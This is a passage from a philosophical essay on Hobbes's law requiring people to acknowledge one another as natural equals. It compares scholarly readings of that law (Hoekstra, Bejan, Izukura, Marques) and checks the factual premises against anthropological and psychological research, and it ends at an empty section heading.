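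Hobbes seems to have worried more about nobles than about slaves. In the preface to his 1629 translation of Thucydides, he calls aristocracy, which literally means rule by the best, "the authority of the *Few*". He also praises Thucydides for seeing that members of the few who feel undervalued are less patient about it than people in a democracy, and that this leads to sedition. Hoekstra thinks Hobbes wanted nobles to doubt that their rank was natural and to show any superiority they had by serving the commonwealth.

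A royalist could have turned this argument against Hobbes by saying that if he judges other doctrines by their consequences, he should judge natural equality the same way. The Levellers were soon appealing to it, so it too gave people pretexts for disturbing the peace.

The answer depends on how limited Hobbes's equality is. Someone who believes in natural hierarchy can claim to be the rightful ruler, but natural equality gives nobody a title to rule anyone else. Hoekstra adds that Hobbes presents natural equality to the radicals as a dangerous condition to escape, not as an ideal. This is a reasonable defence of Hobbes's version of the doctrine, but Hobbes could not ensure that people would adopt it rather than the Levellers' version.

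### Pride and contempt

The need for equal terms does not explain why people must acknowledge one another as equals *by nature*. A lord could agree to an equal covenant while telling the other parties they were his inferiors.

Hobbes thought a peace like that would break down. The eighth law in *Leviathan* forbids people to declare hatred or contempt for anyone "by deed, word, countenance, or gesture". In the matching passage of *De Cive*, he explains that most men would rather lose their lives than suffer reproach. If so, the lord cannot count on fear of death to make the others put up with his insults. Hoekstra observes that some people do not realise they are showing contempt when they act on a belief in their own superiority. Hobbes therefore follows the law against contempt with a separate law against claiming natural superiority.

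Pride is the breach of this law, and Hobbes had it in mind when he chose the title of his book. He took the name from the Book of Job, where God describes a monster called Leviathan and calls him king of the proud. The sovereign's great power is supposed to humble proud people, but Hobbes did not think a commonwealth could last if they never learned to treat others as equals.

Bejan (2022), in *Hobbes against hate speech*, argues that Hobbes worried both that insults start fights and that expressions of contempt give people a lower rank. Jeremy Waldron, who defends laws against hate speech, thought Hobbes had only the first concern, so he set him aside. To explain the second, Bejan draws on J. L. Austin's distinction between the effects of an utterance and what a speaker does in making it. A judge who jeers at a prisoner treats him as somebody who does not count, whether or not this makes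 him angry. Hobbes says in *De Cive* that such judges break the law of nature.

Hobbes's definition of contempt supports Bejan's view. He says that we feel contempt for things we neither desire nor hate, because they do not move us. People who hate an enemy at least concede that he has some power to harm them, but showing contempt for him denies that he matters, which is close to the opposite of acknowledging him.

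Contempt can lower people of any rank. The word "tyrant" once meant simply a monarch, but Hobbes complained that discontented subjects had made it a term of abuse. He thought Greek and Roman books had taught the English that they could lawfully kill a king if they first called him a tyrant. He was equally severe about powerful people who insult the poor. In a passage Bejan quotes from the Latin *Leviathan*, Hobbes asks why the common people, who are many and "much more powerful", should not be revered if the great demand reverence for their power.

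People also had to show respect visibly. In Hobbes's time, men took off their hats to their superiors, and the Levellers and later the Quakers refused. Clarendon sneered that the equality people enjoyed so much in *Leviathan* meant "nothing but keeping on their hats". But Hobbes gave the sovereign the right to decide what signs of respect subjects owe one another. A subject who takes off his hat to a duke need not believe that the duke is better by nature, since he is honouring a rank that the sovereign created.

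The picture at the front of *Leviathan* shows common men wearing their hats in front of their sovereign, which is hard to explain on this account. *Hobbes and Hats* calls this a puzzle because Hobbes treats refusing to take off one's hat before a superior as a standard case of insult.

Bejan uses this material to extend Hoekstra's reading. Hoekstra concentrates on acknowledging equality as a doctrine, but Bejan argues that people must also practise it every day, in how they speak to one another and what they keep to themselves. They need discretion, which includes knowing when to stay silent, and complaisance, a readiness to accommodate others. Law can punish some insults, but it cannot teach all of this.

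Bejan doubts that such practices could remove contempt altogether. If people think well of themselves only by thinking less of others, as she takes Hobbes to believe, some contempt is inevitable. Contempt may even be a bigger problem in a society where everyone expects equal respect. Philip Pettit, whom she quotes, finds this psychology implausible. He says that wanting to be superior is different from wanting not to be inferior, and that people can take satisfaction in equal standing.

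Hobbes's argument requires only that people want not to be inferior, since that is enough to make them refuse unequal terms. On Hobbes's view, many people will have to keep the ninth law while privately believing themselves better than their neighbours. If Pettit is right, the law is easier to keep than Hobbes expected.

### Acknowledging and knowing

People can obey the law in that way because acknowledging something is different from knowing it. In the Latin *De Cive*, Hobbes uses the verb *agnoscere* (to acknowledge), which Hoekstra contrasts with *cognoscere* (to know). In Roman law, *agnoscere* meant accepting a legal duty, and its opposite was to repudiate. A man could "acknowledge" a son by admitting that a child was his, or by adopting a child who was not. The adopting father knows the child is not his by birth, but he takes on the duties of a father, and the child gains the standing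 of a son.

Theologians used the same distinction to criticise people who know something but refuse to act on it. Commenting on Paul's letter to the Romans, Erasmus wrote that an ungrateful man *knows* that someone has been kind to him, but fails to *acknowledge* it when he pretends to owe nothing in return. The kindness in this example is real, but Hoekstra also needs to show that people can acknowledge something without first knowing it to be true, and adoption illustrates this better.

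On Hoekstra's reading, people create their equality by acknowledging it, much as a club could give its members equal votes although some know more than others. Hobbes comes close to saying this in *De Cive*, where he asks what it is to acknowledge people as equals in forming a society, if not to "attribute equall Right and Power" to them. Without this, he says, they would have no reason to join.

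Hobbes also thought people should give one another more than polite words. Hoekstra notes that he expected them to grant one another equal benefits, and *De Cive* gives some idea of what these are. People who make peace keep the right to protect their bodies and the right to air, water and everything else they need to live. Each must allow others whatever rights he claims for himself. Anyone who distributes rights among others must not favour one over another. People should share things they cannot divide, take turns using them, or draw lots for them.

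Some of Hobbes's wording fits less well with the idea of adoption. In *De Cive*, he says that if people are equal, their equality must be "acknowledged", but that if they are unequal, they must be "esteemed" as equal. The change of verb might mean that only a real equality can be acknowledged. *Leviathan* has a similar change, from "acknowledged" to "admitted", but the law that follows requires everyone to "acknowledge" others as equals whether or not they are equal.

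The words "by Nature" are harder to explain. A father who adopts a boy does not have to say that the boy is his son by nature, but the ninth law seems to require people to say that others are their equals by nature. The phrase may mean only "apart from any rank given by law". Acknowledging someone as an equal by nature would then mean claiming no natural title to rule him, which a person could do however talented he was. This interpretation fits the passage, because Hobbes has just said that the inequality now in the world comes from civil laws.

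### Whether Hobbes was following his own rule

If everyone ought to acknowledge natural equality whether or not it is true, Hobbes ought to acknowledge it in his own books. Hoekstra suggests that Hobbes does this in chapter 13 of *Leviathan*. He defends this reading with the general principle that if a writer makes a claim and also holds that everyone should make it regardless of its truth, readers should reconsider what the writer is doing when he makes it.

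Hobbes's ninth law of nature requires people to acknowledge one another as equals, so his own statements of equality are weaker evidence of what he believed. A man who thinks guests should always praise their host's cooking will praise it whether or not he likes the food. The law therefore doesn't show that Hobbes disbelieved in natural equality. Hoekstra needs independent evidence for that, and he finds it in Hobbes's many remarks about people's unequal abilities.

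One objection is that chapter 13 comes before the laws of nature, so Hobbes can hardly be obeying a law he has not yet stated. Hoekstra replies that the laws of nature already apply in the state of nature. He also points to the preface of *De Cive*, where Hobbes says he presented his philosophy out of order for political reasons. This shows that Hobbes was willing to let politics affect the order of his arguments, but not that he did so in *Leviathan*.

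*De Cive* also contains a sentence that favours Goldschmidt. In the chapter on the laws of nature, Hobbes says that "since we are all equall by nature", nobody should claim more right than he grants to others, unless he has gained it fairly by agreement. Here equality looks like the reason for the rule. Hoekstra could plausibly answer that Hobbes means equality of right, since the sentence is about right. But that equality would still be a reason for the rule, not merely something the rule requires people to say.

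Hoekstra's account of the ninth law does not depend on whether Hobbes privately believed that people are equal. Hobbes himself says the law holds even if they are unequal, and he could have thought this while believing that they are equal.

### "Overwhelming, widespread, and manifest"

Hoekstra still holds that Hobbes's case for government depends on there being no natural inequalities that are "overwhelming, widespread, and manifest". Bejan describes Hoekstra as showing that Hobbes's natural equality is "wholly artificial". That fits the equality people grant one another, but not the argument for granting it, which depends on the absence of such inequalities.

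The condition matters most to the claim that nobody can have a secure peace without the agreement of the people he would otherwise fight. A man with an overwhelming advantage does not need their agreement, because he can defeat them. If his advantage is also manifest, they may stop thinking of themselves as his equals and accept terms they would otherwise have refused. If many people had such advantages over others, the argument would fail in many of their dealings.

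Inequality that falls short of this need not prevent peace. Hoekstra thinks that, for Hobbes, civil peace generally begins with inequality, when the winner of a conflict gains power over the losers and they consent to obey him. Even then, he says, they can escape conflict only if they acknowledge natural equality. He presumably means that the winner must base his authority on the losers' consent and not on being a better kind of man. The winner has reason to care about their consent as long as they could still harm him.

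Hoekstra's condition may be too weak for the law as Hobbes states it. Suppose one person among a thousand has irresistible power and knows it. This inequality is not widespread, so the condition is met. But the ninth law requires *every* man to acknowledge the others as his equals, and this man has no reason of safety to do so, even if nobody else has noticed how powerful he is. To give everyone such a reason, the argument needs the stricter condition that nobody both has an overwhelming advantage and knows it.

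Hobbes's own appeal to the great has the same limit. He tells them to respect the common people because the common people, being many, are more powerful than they are. This gives the great a reason for respect only while the common people remain more powerful.

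## What kind of postulate equality could be

On Hoekstra's reading, Hobbes calls people equal because they ought to acknowledge one another as equals. This reading explains why he would write "all men are equal", but not what sort of statement it is. It could be a lie told for everyone's good, a working assumption, or something closer to a grant. The difference matters because each fails in different circumstances. A lie, for example, stops working when people realize it is false, while a grant need not deceive anyone.

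### Six meanings of "postulate"

The least flattering possibility is that equality is a *useful falsehood*, which people spread because society will do better if others believe it. In the "noble lie" of Plato's *Republic*, Socrates proposes telling citizens that a god mixed gold into the souls of those fit to rule, and iron and bronze into the souls of farmers and craftsmen. Hobbes might have taught equality for a similar reason, although Plato's lie taught inequality. Hoekstra sees why this idea is tempting, since Hobbes thought the law could oblige people to say false things or keep quiet about true ones. But Hoekstra wants to look for other explanations first.

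Hoekstra also considers whether Hobbes's readers might persuade themselves to believe in equality for the sake of peace. Blaise Pascal made a similar argument about God, saying that people should bring themselves to believe because they might gain an infinite reward. Hoekstra thinks Hobbes would not have accepted this, because Hobbes denied that people can believe things on command.

Hobbes may instead have meant equality as a *rough generalisation*, true in most cases and safe to act on. He says, for example, that people try to preserve themselves, although he describes some who do not. A lawmaker setting a penalty can still assume that most people fear death. Hoekstra objects that this reading is much weaker than some of Hobbes's statements about equality. It also gives no firm guidance about somebody who is plainly exceptional, so people would have to fall back on prudence, which Hobbes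 considered less reliable than reason.

A *presumption* tells people what to assume until they have enough evidence against it. A court presumes that a defendant is innocent, partly because punishing an innocent person is worse than releasing a guilty one. Hoekstra cites the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, who emphasised in *On Presumption* (1983) that people may adopt a presumption because of its moral or social effects. This suits Hobbes quite well, because treating an equal as an inferior may start a fight, while treating an inferior as an equal usually does little harm. But evidence can overturn an ordinary presumption, whereas the ninth law holds even if nature has made people unequal.

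People can also reason from an assumption for a particular purpose without believing it, which Michael Bratman calls *acceptance in a context*. A builder who expects a roof to cost between £20,000 and £30,000 may budget for £30,000, although she would not bet on that figure. She uses it in her calculations, which is more than acting as if the roof will cost that much. Hoekstra draws on Bratman to explain how danger and the need to cooperate affect what people take for granted. A proud man could accept his neighbour's equality in this way while working out terms of peace. But he could do so silently, and Hobbes wanted people to show their neighbours that they acknowledged them as equals.

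A *conferred status* exists because people grant it. When a country naturalises a foreigner, it makes her a citizen, and an official who then calls her a citizen is right even though she was born elsewhere. Similarly, people could be equals because they had granted one another equal standing.

Hobbes had his own account of postulates in geometry. Euclid asks his readers to grant that they can draw a straight line between any two points. In *De Corpore* (part 1, chapter 6), Hobbes says that such postulates are principles "of Construction onely", which belong to practice and not to science. Equality could be a principle of construction in this sense if people had to grant it before they could build a commonwealth. Hoekstra cites the passage only in a note about the order of Hobbes's arguments, but Hobbes himself compared geometry with civil philosophy. He thought both could offer proofs because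 people make figures and commonwealths themselves. The comparison is not exact, since Euclid asks readers to grant that they *can* do something, while the ninth law of nature concerns what they *ought* to do.

The six also differ in what would defeat them:

| Kind of postulate | Who has to believe it | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Useful falsehood | The audience | The audience sees through it |
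| Rough generalisation | Anyone who relies on it, as true of most cases | Too many exceptions |
| Presumption | Nobody | Strong enough evidence against it |
| Acceptance in a context | Nobody | A change in the purpose or the risks |
| Conferred status | Nobody | The people who grant it refuse or withdraw it |
| Principle of construction | Nobody | People cannot build what they need it for |

### Where Hoekstra settles

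Hoekstra comes closest to conferred status. As with adoption, *treating* people as equals involves no false statement.

Hoekstra then raises the difficulty that Gamma might insist on knowing whether Alpha thinks him his equal by nature. If Alpha replies that Gamma is his inferior and that he is only being polite to keep Gamma quiet, his politeness will have achieved nothing. Hoekstra concludes that if Alpha cannot avoid answering, Hobbes would require him to say yes, even if he believes the answer is no.

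Hoekstra does not think Alpha has to deceive anyone, as the noble lie would require. Hobbes held that a sentence can look like a statement but serve another purpose. People who call God omniscient, for example, are praising him, not reporting what they know of his nature. "You are my equal" could be what Hoekstra calls a "peace claim" rather than a "truth claim". He compares it to telling someone it was nice to meet them. The other person can accept the courtesy without proof of sincerity, although it will probably fail if the speaker is obviously lying.

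### Izukura and the equality of weakness

Like Hoekstra, Yoshimi Izukura denies that Hobbes was simply describing people. In *ホッブズにおける人間の平等について* ("Hobbes on Human Equality"), Izukura argues that Hobbes's equality is a normative claim that anyone in a war of all against all would admit. The evidence includes the words "ought to admit" in *The Elements of Law*.

Izukura begins with several apparent contradictions in Hobbes. Hobbes says that equality leads to war, but also that peace requires it. He blames the war on people who know they are equal, but also on vain people who refuse to admit it. Izukura thinks these contradictions arise because Hobbes combined two arguments that run in opposite directions. The analysis works back from ordinary human behaviour to the war of all against all, and the synthesis starts from that war and works out the rules people need to escape it. Although Hobbes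 puts equality at the beginning of chapter 13, Izukura thinks people discover it only at the end of the analysis, when they imagine themselves in the war. It then becomes the starting point for the laws of nature.

Izukura uses chapter 10 of *Leviathan* to explain why people would have to imagine a war to discover that they are equal. Hobbes says there that wealth, good looks, eloquence and reputation are forms of power largely because they get other people to help. He also says that a man's value is his price, meaning what others would give for the use of his power, so a good general is worth more in wartime than in peacetime. In ordinary life, people depend on help from others and compete for the good opinion that brings it. They lose that help in a war of all against all, and each is left with only a body that others can easily destroy. The equality they discover is therefore one of weakness.

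This is a good explanation of why equality is easier to overlook at court than on a battlefield. It also explains how people who disagree about almost everything could agree that peace is good. But it works only if there is almost no cooperation in the state of nature, and in chapter 13 Hobbes lets the weak form alliances there. A man with many allies would still have power borrowed from others. People could also learn from the fear of violent death that they are all weak without learning that they are *equally* weak.

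Izukura's reading depends on the facts more than it first appears to. The fragility of the human body is necessary, though not sufficient, for recognising the equality of weakness. Izukura also says that Hobbes's scheme would secure peace "as long as human conditions do not change radically". So this postulate would lose its support if some people ceased to be fragile.

Irrera (2017), in *Human Interaction in the State of Nature*, also discusses what people gain by imagining themselves as equals. She finds an early form of equal respect in their recognition that they can hurt one another. She compares it with what Stephen Hudson called respect for an obstacle, which people show to anything that can block their plans. A sailor respects a reef in this way, but will stop if he gets a ship that no reef can damage. A strong man could likewise stop respecting neighbours who could no longer hurt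 him. Irrera thinks the laws of nature provide a better basis for respect, because they require people to allow others the same rights they claim for themselves.

### Marques and the tact of the successful

Marques argues that the ninth law exists to play down a real inequality in foresight, which matters much more under a stable government than in the state of nature. In his terms, people stay in the same order under such a government, but the distances between them grow.

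Suppose that in the state of nature the person with more foresight has a standard of living of 11 and his neighbour has 10. Under government, the first might have 60 and the second 20. Both are better off, but the gap has grown from 1 to 40. Marques thinks the ninth law requires the successful man to declare in public, firmly and convincingly, that he believes everyone is equal by nature. He gives up little by doing so, and he has the most to lose if the commonwealth collapses.

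Marques compares this with a society of masters and slaves, in which the neighbour might have only 5. The neighbour would then be worse off than in the state of nature and would have good reason to rebel. Marques gives the example of Sparta, which had to work hard to hold down its serfs, the helots. He concludes that Hobbes condemned slavery as a breach of the ninth law. That goes too far, since Hobbes accepted mastery by conquest and the ninth law excludes only the claim that some people are slaves *by nature*.

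Marques therefore comes closer than Hoekstra to treating equality as a noble lie. He reports Bento Prado Neto's remark that the ninth law forbids anyone to state it in full, because a full statement would admit the inequality it is meant to hide. But Hobbes does state it in full, printing the words "if Nature have made men unequall" just before the law. A writer who wanted to conceal the possibility of inequality would hardly have printed those words.

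Marques also confines the law too narrowly when he says it concerns people who already live under government. Hobbes's reason for the law concerns how peace begins: people will not "enter into conditions of Peace" except on equal terms. Marques's account explains why successful people should keep obeying the law once peace is established, but to explain why they should accept it in the first place, he has to appeal to the danger of the state of nature. He himself says that beings who were plainly superior and had nothing to fear could exploit others as people exploit animals, without breaking any law of nature.

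### Reciprocity

Marques says that Joel Kidder's 1983 article first drew his attention to the difficulties of the ninth law. In her 2009 book, Lloyd bases the laws of nature in general on reciprocity, the principle that people act against reason if they do what they would condemn in others. Hobbes sums up the laws similarly, telling people not to do to others what they would not have done to themselves.

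This could support the ninth law. Most people would be angry if a neighbour called them his natural servants, so they would be acting against reason if they said the same of him. Unlike an argument from fear, this one might apply to somebody with irresistible power, since he too could resent an insult.

A convinced Aristotelian could escape the argument from reciprocity, though. He could say that he would accept a servant's place if he were a natural servant, but that he isn't one. He would be consistent, since he would be applying the same rule to everyone. Reciprocity requires people to treat similar cases alike, and the Aristotelian denies that he and his neighbour are similar cases. The ninth law settles that question by requiring him to count his neighbour as an equal. Reciprocity therefore explains well what people owe one another once they have accepted the ninth law, but it is less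 successful as a reason to accept that law.

Rendón also gives the other person's standing a moral basis. On his reading, Hobbes traces civil life to people's recognition of one another's rights, and this recognition gets its force from each person's conscience rather than from state coercion. This reading fits Hobbes's claim that the laws of nature always bind the conscience, but it is harder to reconcile with his view that people cannot safely act on those laws until some power makes others keep them.

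### How a postulate could start a war

The most obvious objection to the postulate reading is that calling people equal cannot make them fight. In chapter 13, Hobbes explains war by people's equal ability and equal hope. If he called people equal there only because his ninth law requires it, his explanation of war would rest on a polite concession rather than a fact about them.

Hoekstra can reply that war results from people's *presumption* that they are at least their rivals' equals, whatever their real abilities, and not from the equality they grant one another. The ninth law is supposed to stop them provoking one another in this condition. Different kinds of equality can, unsurprisingly, have opposite effects.

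This reply is sound, but it limits the postulate reading. Presumption is a fact about people, and so is the absence of anyone whose superiority is large, obvious and lasting. So at least part of what Hobbes says about equality in chapter 13 has to be true for his explanation to work. The same difficulty applies to Izukura's reading, but Izukura is willing to accept the consequence that Hobbes proved only that war is possible wherever people live together, not that the state of nature must be a war of all against all.

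### Whether the argument is circular

Marques sets out another objection, which concerns the order of Hobbes's argument:

1. People are equal.
2. So without government they are at war, and have reason to seek peace.
3. The laws of nature tell them how to get it.
4. One of these laws is that people must acknowledge one another as equals.

Hobbes seems to end where he began, with natural equality. This is even more striking in the Latin *Leviathan*, where, as Marques points out, the ninth law is simply that men are by nature equal to one another.

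Marques's solution is that step 1 concerns the state of nature and step 4 concerns civil society. He does not think it is enough to say that step 1 states a fact and step 4 tells people to recognise it. People must already *recognise* that they are equal in order to distrust one another and strike first, so step 4 would still seem to add nothing.

A simpler solution is to distinguish what people have to recognise in each chapter. In chapter 13, they need to recognise that their neighbours may be able to kill them or take what they have. In chapter 15, the ninth law requires them to acknowledge that their neighbours are not their natural inferiors. Someone can do the first without the second, so the ninth law adds a further requirement. A slave-owner who sleeps with a pistol under his pillow knows that his slaves could kill him, but still calls them his inferiors by nature.

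Hoekstra's version is not circular either, because it does not need equality of standing as a premise. He thinks Hobbes asserts equality because of the duty to acknowledge it, but Hoekstra derives that duty from the need for peace and from people's refusal to accept unequal terms.

### Whether it would restrain the proud

A more practical worry is that people will not keep to a postulate they believe to be false. A duke who is certain of his natural superiority may say that everyone is equal, but he will probably not act on it once he loses his temper.

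Hoekstra describes two ways for Hobbes to deal with people who believe they are superior. Hobbes can try to persuade them that they are less superior than they think, which is why he reminds them how easily anyone can die. If that fails, he can still give them a reason to grant equality without giving up their belief. Marques adds that their wealth and rank depend on the peace.

The objection is much more damaging to a noble lie than to a conferred status. A noble lie has to deceive its audience, and Hobbes told his readers that the law would hold even if equality were false. A status can survive this openness. Everyone knows that a banknote is only paper, but shopkeepers accept it because they expect others to do the same. The duke can likewise accept his neighbour's standing because he expects others to accept it.

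But a shopkeeper stops accepting banknotes if he thinks nobody else will take them. Similarly, a man who grants equality in the state of nature cannot be sure that his neighbours will return it. Even under a sovereign who punishes insults, the duke may feel no respect. Hobbes accepted that some people could not be persuaded, and in a note to *De Cive* he describes people too proud to accept the equal conditions that any society needs. Others can exclude such a man if they are strong enough, but the postulate alone will not restrain him.

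### Whether experience teaches equality

Hobbes also writes as if he had observed that people are equal. In chapter 13 of *Leviathan*, he says that he *finds* a greater equality in their minds than in their strength. In *De Cive*, he asks readers to look at grown men and consider how fragile the body is. This suggests that he is not only asking readers to grant that people are equal.

Izukura answers by pointing to the introduction to *Leviathan*, where Hobbes says that readers can test his account of the passions only by asking whether they find the same passions in themselves. Imagining the war is part of that test, and readers who feel the fear of violent death will see why they should admit equality. On this view, experience matters to the argument because it prepares people to accept a norm.

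Hobbes asks anyone who doubts his account of the state of nature to consider their own behaviour. Such a person arms himself for a journey and locks his doors at night, although he lives under laws. This is good evidence that he thinks other people are dangerous, but not that he thinks them his equals, since he would lock his door against a weaker thief too. Hobbes's observations therefore establish the danger that makes it worthwhile to acknowledge others as equals. But Hobbes also says he "finds" equality, which reads like a report of fact, and the postulate reading does not fully explain this.

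### Which postulate fits best

Reading equality as a conferred status best explains the ninth law. Hobbes tells people to "allow", "admit" and "attribute" equality, and they can do all three without first proving that it exists. This reading also explains the Latin version, "Men are by nature equal". That would be a strange law if it were a description, since nobody can obey one, but it makes sense as a declaration that confers a status, as when a legislature declares that all residents are citizens. The words "by nature" are still awkward, unless they mean only "apart from any rank given by law".

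Under Hobbes's idea of a principle of construction, people have to grant equal status at the outset because they need it to make the commonwealth. They cannot wait for proof from the commonwealth that they deserve it. A presumption of equality would also get them started, but the first clear proof of somebody's superiority could end it.

The opening claim of chapter 13, by contrast, reads most naturally as a rough generalisation about people's powers, and Hobbes's explanation of war would fail if that generalisation were badly wrong. As Hoekstra suggests, he may have overstated it to get proud readers to accept the ninth law, but a claim exaggerated for a political purpose can still be a claim about the facts.

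Equal status also depends on facts. A court can enforce a foreigner's citizenship against officials who would rather ignore it, but no court can enforce equality in the state of nature, so people will grant it only if their neighbours' pride and strength give them a reason to.

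## What the evidence says about the facts each reading needs

The factual reading of Hobbes assumes that people are dangerous to one another, and its more ambitious version also assumes that equal experience makes them equally prudent. The postulate reading assumes that people think themselves at least as good as their neighbours and will refuse peace on unequal terms. Anthropologists, psychologists and economists have studied questions close to all four claims.

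The studies of weapons, skill, self-regard and bargaining described here were not designed to test Hobbes. The researchers measured things that resemble what he was writing about, such as muscle instead of the power to kill. *Myths about the State of Nature and the Reality of Stateless Societies* uses anthropology against him, but on a different point, the claim that everyone is better off under a state than without one.

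### Weapons, coalitions and muscle

The anthropologist James Woodburn came closest to Hobbes's claim that the weakest can kill the strongest. He argued in 1982 that among hunter-gatherers such as the Hadza of northern Tanzania, every man has weapons that can kill people as well as animals, and can use them on someone who is asleep or alone in the bush. A man who tries to dominate the others therefore risks an ambush, however strong he is. *Fiercely Egalitarian* (Thomson, Lew-Levy and colleagues, 2025) reports Woodburn's related observation that everyone in many such groups can get the raw materials for weapons.

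Among chimpanzees, a male's rank depends heavily on his physical prowess. *Zoon politikon* (Gintis, van Schaik and Boehm, 2019) argues that lethal weapons, together with people's dependence on one another, undermined this kind of hierarchy among early humans, so that leaders had to rely on persuasion and the group could control them. This is a hypothesis about the distant past, which the paper supports by comparing living primates and modern peoples.

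Hobbes also said that the weak could kill the strong by joining together. Boehm (1993) studied how groups restrain people who want to dominate them. Earlier anthropologists had listed many automatic causes of equality, such as a nomadic life that stops people from piling up possessions. Boehm argued that followers also keep their leaders down on purpose. He called the result a "reverse dominance hierarchy" because the many dominate the few.

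Thomson and colleagues looked for such behaviour in a large database of ethnographies, which are anthropologists' reports on the peoples they study. They sorted 666 observations of four African hunter-gatherer groups by theme. In three of the groups, people formed coalitions to suppress anyone who acted like a superior. The fourth group was more "delayed-return", meaning that its members did more work whose benefits came later, and it used fewer methods of keeping people equal.

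These coalitions help Hobbes against critics who doubted that the weak could combine reliably. In the three groups they do combine, and without a sovereign to hold them to their agreements. But they seldom need to kill anyone. Thomson and colleagues found six practices that keep people equal:

- moving between camps
- open access to resources and information
- sharing
- leadership without coercion
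- settling decisions and disputes by consensus
- reinforcing social norms, for example by ridicule

According to a secondhand account of Boehm's work, sanctions against overbearing leaders usually demand little of the people who impose them and do not normally involve physical punishment. Leaders may still yield to ridicule because they fear being killed, even if nobody carries out the threat. But a man who is bullied in one camp can also move to another, and that possibility may be what restrains leaders. The observations do not distinguish between these explanations.

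Thomson and colleagues also chose these groups partly because they were known to be egalitarian. Their first search covered 73 hunter-gatherer cultures worldwide. They read 400 paragraphs, and most of the relevant ones described some form of hierarchy, though they warn that their search terms may have skewed this result. Still, hunters in hierarchical societies have weapons too. Hawkes (2000), in *Hunting and the Evolution of Egalitarian Societies*, points to the many unequal hunter-gatherer societies in Aboriginal Australia. McCall and Widerquist (2015), in *The Evolution of Equality*, suggest that universal access to the means of coercion may explain only a weak egalitarianism, one without any real political hierarchy.

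Hawkes has a different explanation for why the Hadza have little hierarchy, which does not depend on their being dangerous to one another. Hadza men compete by hunting large animals, but an average hunter gets one on only 3.4 per cent of days, or about once a month. She argues that such unpredictable success undercuts hierarchy. If she is right, luck helps keep any hunter's superiority from lasting. That would support the premise Hobbes's account of war needs, that nobody's superiority is large, obvious and lasting, without showing that anyone can kill anyone.

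*Costs and benefits of fat-free muscle mass in men* (Lassek and Gaulin, 2009) reports that men have on average 61 per cent more muscle than women, a difference of three standard deviations (a measure of how widely people are spread around the average). If muscle mass follows a bell curve with the same spread in both sexes, a man picked at random has more muscle than a woman picked at random about 98 times in 100, and about one woman in 740 has more than the average man.

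Lassek and Gaulin (2022) found a somewhat smaller gap in a later dataset of 2,106 men and 1,696 women aged 16 to 29, none of them overweight. The men had 41 per cent more lean tissue, which includes organs as well as muscle. On the same assumptions, the man would have more lean tissue in about 97 of every 100 male-female pairs.

Adults are plainly not equal in strength. Hobbes says in chapter 20 of *Leviathan* that men do not *always* surpass women in strength or prudence by enough to settle who should rule without a war. His claim holds if there are any exceptions, but exceptions in muscular strength are rare.

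These figures do not measure who can kill whom. Lassek and Gaulin's 2009 study was about whether muscular men have more sexual partners, need more food and have weaker immune defences. Muscle matters much less in killing a sleeping victim than in a wrestling match. A proper test of Hobbes's claim would compare the strength of killers and their victims in a society without police, and count the attempts that failed. The anthropological evidence makes it likely that everyone in a small band of armed hunters is vulnerable, but not that everyone is equally vulnerable.

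### Practice and skill

Psychologists have tested an idea about skill that resembles Hobbes's claim that equal time gives equal prudence. In 1993 K. Anders Ericsson and his colleagues compared violinists of different skill levels. By the age of 20, the best had practised for more than 10,000 hours on average, the good ones for about 7,800 and the least accomplished for about 4,600. Differences in skill between violinists might therefore come mostly from differences in how long they had practised.

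Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald (2014) checked this in *Deliberate Practice and Performance in Music, Games, Sports, Education, and Professions*, a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 88 studies with more than 11,000 participants in all. Each study measured people's performance and their accumulated deliberate practice, defined as structured activities designed to improve performance. They calculated how much of the variance in performance, a measure of how much people differ, was associated with differences in practice.

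If equal practice made people equally skilled, the answer would be close to 100 per cent, apart from errors of measurement. Macnamara and colleagues found much less. The last column of the table gives a rough idea of what their percentages mean. It assumes that practice really causes the differences it predicts, and that everything else would stay the same if everyone practised equally:

| Field | Share of variance that practice explains | How much the spread in performance would shrink with equal practice |
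|---|---|---|
| Games | 26% | about 14% |
| Music | 21% | about 11% |
| Sports | 18% | about 9% |
| Education | 4% | about 2% |
| Professions | less than 1% | less than 1% |

The standard deviation shrinks by less than the share of variance explained because variance uses squared differences. If practice explains 26 per cent of the variance, 0.74 of it remains, and the standard deviation is √0.74, or about 0.86, of what it was. Chess players who had all practised equally would still differ nearly as much as they do now. The percentages come from the original paper, which its authors corrected in a *Corrigendum* (2018).

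Some of the unexplained variance arises because people misremember how long they have practised. Macnamara and colleagues report in *The Relationship Between Deliberate Practice and Performance in Sports* (2016) that an earlier reanalysis tried to correct for this error in chess and music, and that practice then explained about a third of the variance. Even so, if everyone practised equally, the spread in performance would shrink by only about 18 per cent. Defenders of practice also object that such analyses count activities that are not training. Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald reply in *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?* (2020) by asking whether the deliberate practice view is clear enough to test.

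People mostly acquire prudence without structured exercises, unlike skill at the violin. The professions seem to be the closest comparison, and practice explains almost none of the differences in performance there. But people in a profession have usually been selected and trained, so a study of them may understate how much experience helps a complete beginner.

These studies count against Hobbes's reason for expecting people to become equally prudent in the state of nature, because equal time does not produce equal skill in any of the five fields. The results fit better with his remark in *The Elements of Law* that quick people observe more in less time. The studies do not settle whether people would become equally prudent in the state of nature.

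### How people rate themselves

Hobbes also thought that nearly everyone considers himself wiser than nearly everyone else. Psychologists have found a milder form of this, the better-than-average effect, in which people rate themselves above their average peer. *The Better-Than-Average Effect in Comparative Self-Evaluation* (Zell, Strickhouser and colleagues, 2020) pooled 291 samples from 124 articles, with more than 950,000 participants. On average, people rated themselves 0.78 standard deviations above their average peer. If the differences between people's ratings of themselves and of their peers follow a bell curve, about 78 people in 100 rate themselves above average.

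The size of the effect depends on what researchers ask and whom they ask. Zell and colleagues found that it is larger for personality traits than for abilities, which weakens the support for Hobbes, since wisdom is closer to an ability. It is also larger when people compare themselves directly with a peer than when they rate each separately. European Americans show more of it than East Asians, especially for individualistic traits. Zell and colleagues are more concerned about some parts of this literature than others because of publication bias, the tendency of journals to print striking results and leave out unremarkable ones.

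They also found some support for Hobbes's link between vanity and contentment. People who rate themselves above average tend to be more satisfied with their lives, but the correlation is moderate (0.33) and explains only about 11 per cent of the variance in satisfaction. Hoekstra was right that people can think highly of themselves without being content.

Even a mild effect could be enough for the ninth law, which needs people only to think themselves at least equal to those they are making peace with. But participants in these studies compared themselves with their peers. A farm labourer may think himself wiser than most farm labourers and still believe that the lord of the manor is his superior. Hobbes needs the labourer to think himself the lord's equal too, which a comparison with an average peer does not test.

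### Whether people refuse unequal terms

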